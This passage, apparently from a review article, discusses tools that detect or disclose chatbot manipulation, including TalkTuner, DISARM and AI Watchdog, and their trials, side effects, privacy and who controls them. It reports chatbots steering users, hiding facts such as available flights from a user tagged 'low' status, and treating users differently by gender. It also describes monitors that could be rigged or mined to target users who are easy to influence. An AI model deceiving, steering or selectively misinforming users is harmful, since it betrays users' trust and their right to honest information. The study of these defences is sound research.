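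This reveals a kind of influence that a tactic detector would miss. When the researchers set the user's status to "low" and asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot said there were no direct flights, although it had offered them earlier. A user who saw only the second answer would have had no reason to suspect anything.

Nineteen people tried TalkTuner. After six turns, its guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Many participants used the controls to look for stereotypes, and three found that the chatbot gave more detailed answers when they set the gender to male. Five found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its guesses were correct, which is risky because a chatbot can guess a user's age correctly and still mislead them. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the panel made the chatbot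 less persuasive.

Other tools scan websites or chats for manipulative patterns. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that most of this research measures detection, what users learn or how useful they find the tool, rather than whether their decisions change. SHIELD, for example, produces warnings about manipulative companion chatbots, but its developers evaluated it on machine-generated, single-turn conversations. Dark Pita lets users alter manipulative features of websites and apps. Fifteen people used it for two weeks, but its developers didn't assess whether it changed their behaviour. Karny and colleagues tested their drift display in a randomised trial, but measured how well people judged the chatbot rather than whether they resisted it.

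### The side effects of warnings

A warning about one chatbot can affect how people see others. Before and after the DISARM trial, participants rated how far AI assistants in general have their users' best interests in mind. The rating fell from 4.6 to 4.2 among DISARM users and barely changed in the other group. Trust in the competence and honesty of AI assistants fell in both groups, as did willingness to act on their advice without checking it.

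Smith and colleagues attribute the general decline in trust to talking to a manipulative chatbot. But the researchers had just told all the participants that the chatbot was manipulative, which could have lowered their trust by itself. Some loss of trust may be healthy, since people who check advice more often will catch more mistakes. It becomes harmful if they start rejecting good advice, and neither trial measured whether they did.

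Users may also get used to warnings and stop reading them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which repeated warnings lost their effect, though more slowly when their appearance varied. The dog barked at nearly half of the replies in their trial, but people used it for less than an hour. In everyday use, where manipulation is probably much rarer and most alerts would be false, users would have good reason to ignore it. DISARM partly avoids this problem by interrupting only once, but its wiggling button could become just as easy to ignore. Trials lasting weeks, with realistic rates of manipulation, would show how quickly the benefit fades.

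When AI Watchdog misses a manipulative reply, its on-screen dog keeps sitting calmly beside the reply, which may give the user false confidence that it is safe. Researchers could test this by comparing how often people follow the chatbot after a missed reply, with and without the dog on screen. This trial is too small to give a clear answer, because the detector missed only about 38 scripted patterns in total in the group with dismissable warnings.

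A display that alerts users to manipulation can also make them feel safe enough to stay when it would be better to close the chat and ask someone else. Smith and colleagues worry about this kind of interface, which they call a "protective honeypot". Participants in their trial had to send at least seven messages, so it couldn't show whether disclosures help people leave. A display could include a button that opens a new conversation with a different assistant, and researchers could record how often people use it.

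### Privacy and control of the monitor

A monitor has to process everything the user and the chatbot write. In a survey that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, 82% of people rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. AI Watchdog sent each exchange to a detector that the researchers hosted. They want future versions to run on the user's own device, which is one reason they chose an openly available model. But that model's 70 billion parameters are too many for most personal computers, so a private version would need a smaller model that is about as accurate.

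The monitor's records could also help someone manipulate people. In the AI Watchdog trial, participants who trusted AI more were somewhat more likely to go along with the chatbot's steering (a correlation of 0.22) and reported less manipulation (−0.33). The researchers measured trust after the conversations, so the conversations may have partly caused it. Still, a company with months of records could see directly which users ignore warnings and follow recommendations, and advertisers would most want to reach those users.

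Poonsiriwong and colleagues also point out that the monitor itself influences users. The dismissable warnings changed people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation, and whoever controls the monitor decides what triggers a warning. A hotel chain could offer a free monitor that warns users when a chatbot praises its competitors but not when it praises the chain's own hotels. The researchers therefore want independent audits of monitors as well as chatbots.

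An independent monitor has less reason to protect the chatbot's owner, but it usually has only the text. The owner has more information but may profit from the steering. If the owner knows a reply is manipulative and wants to protect the user, withholding the reply is better than tagging it. Smith and colleagues similarly suggest that future systems could use the chatbot's internal plan to stop a manipulative reply before it reaches the user. Warnings are most needed when the owner can't or won't block manipulative replies, and the monitor will then probably lack the perfect labels that DISARM had.
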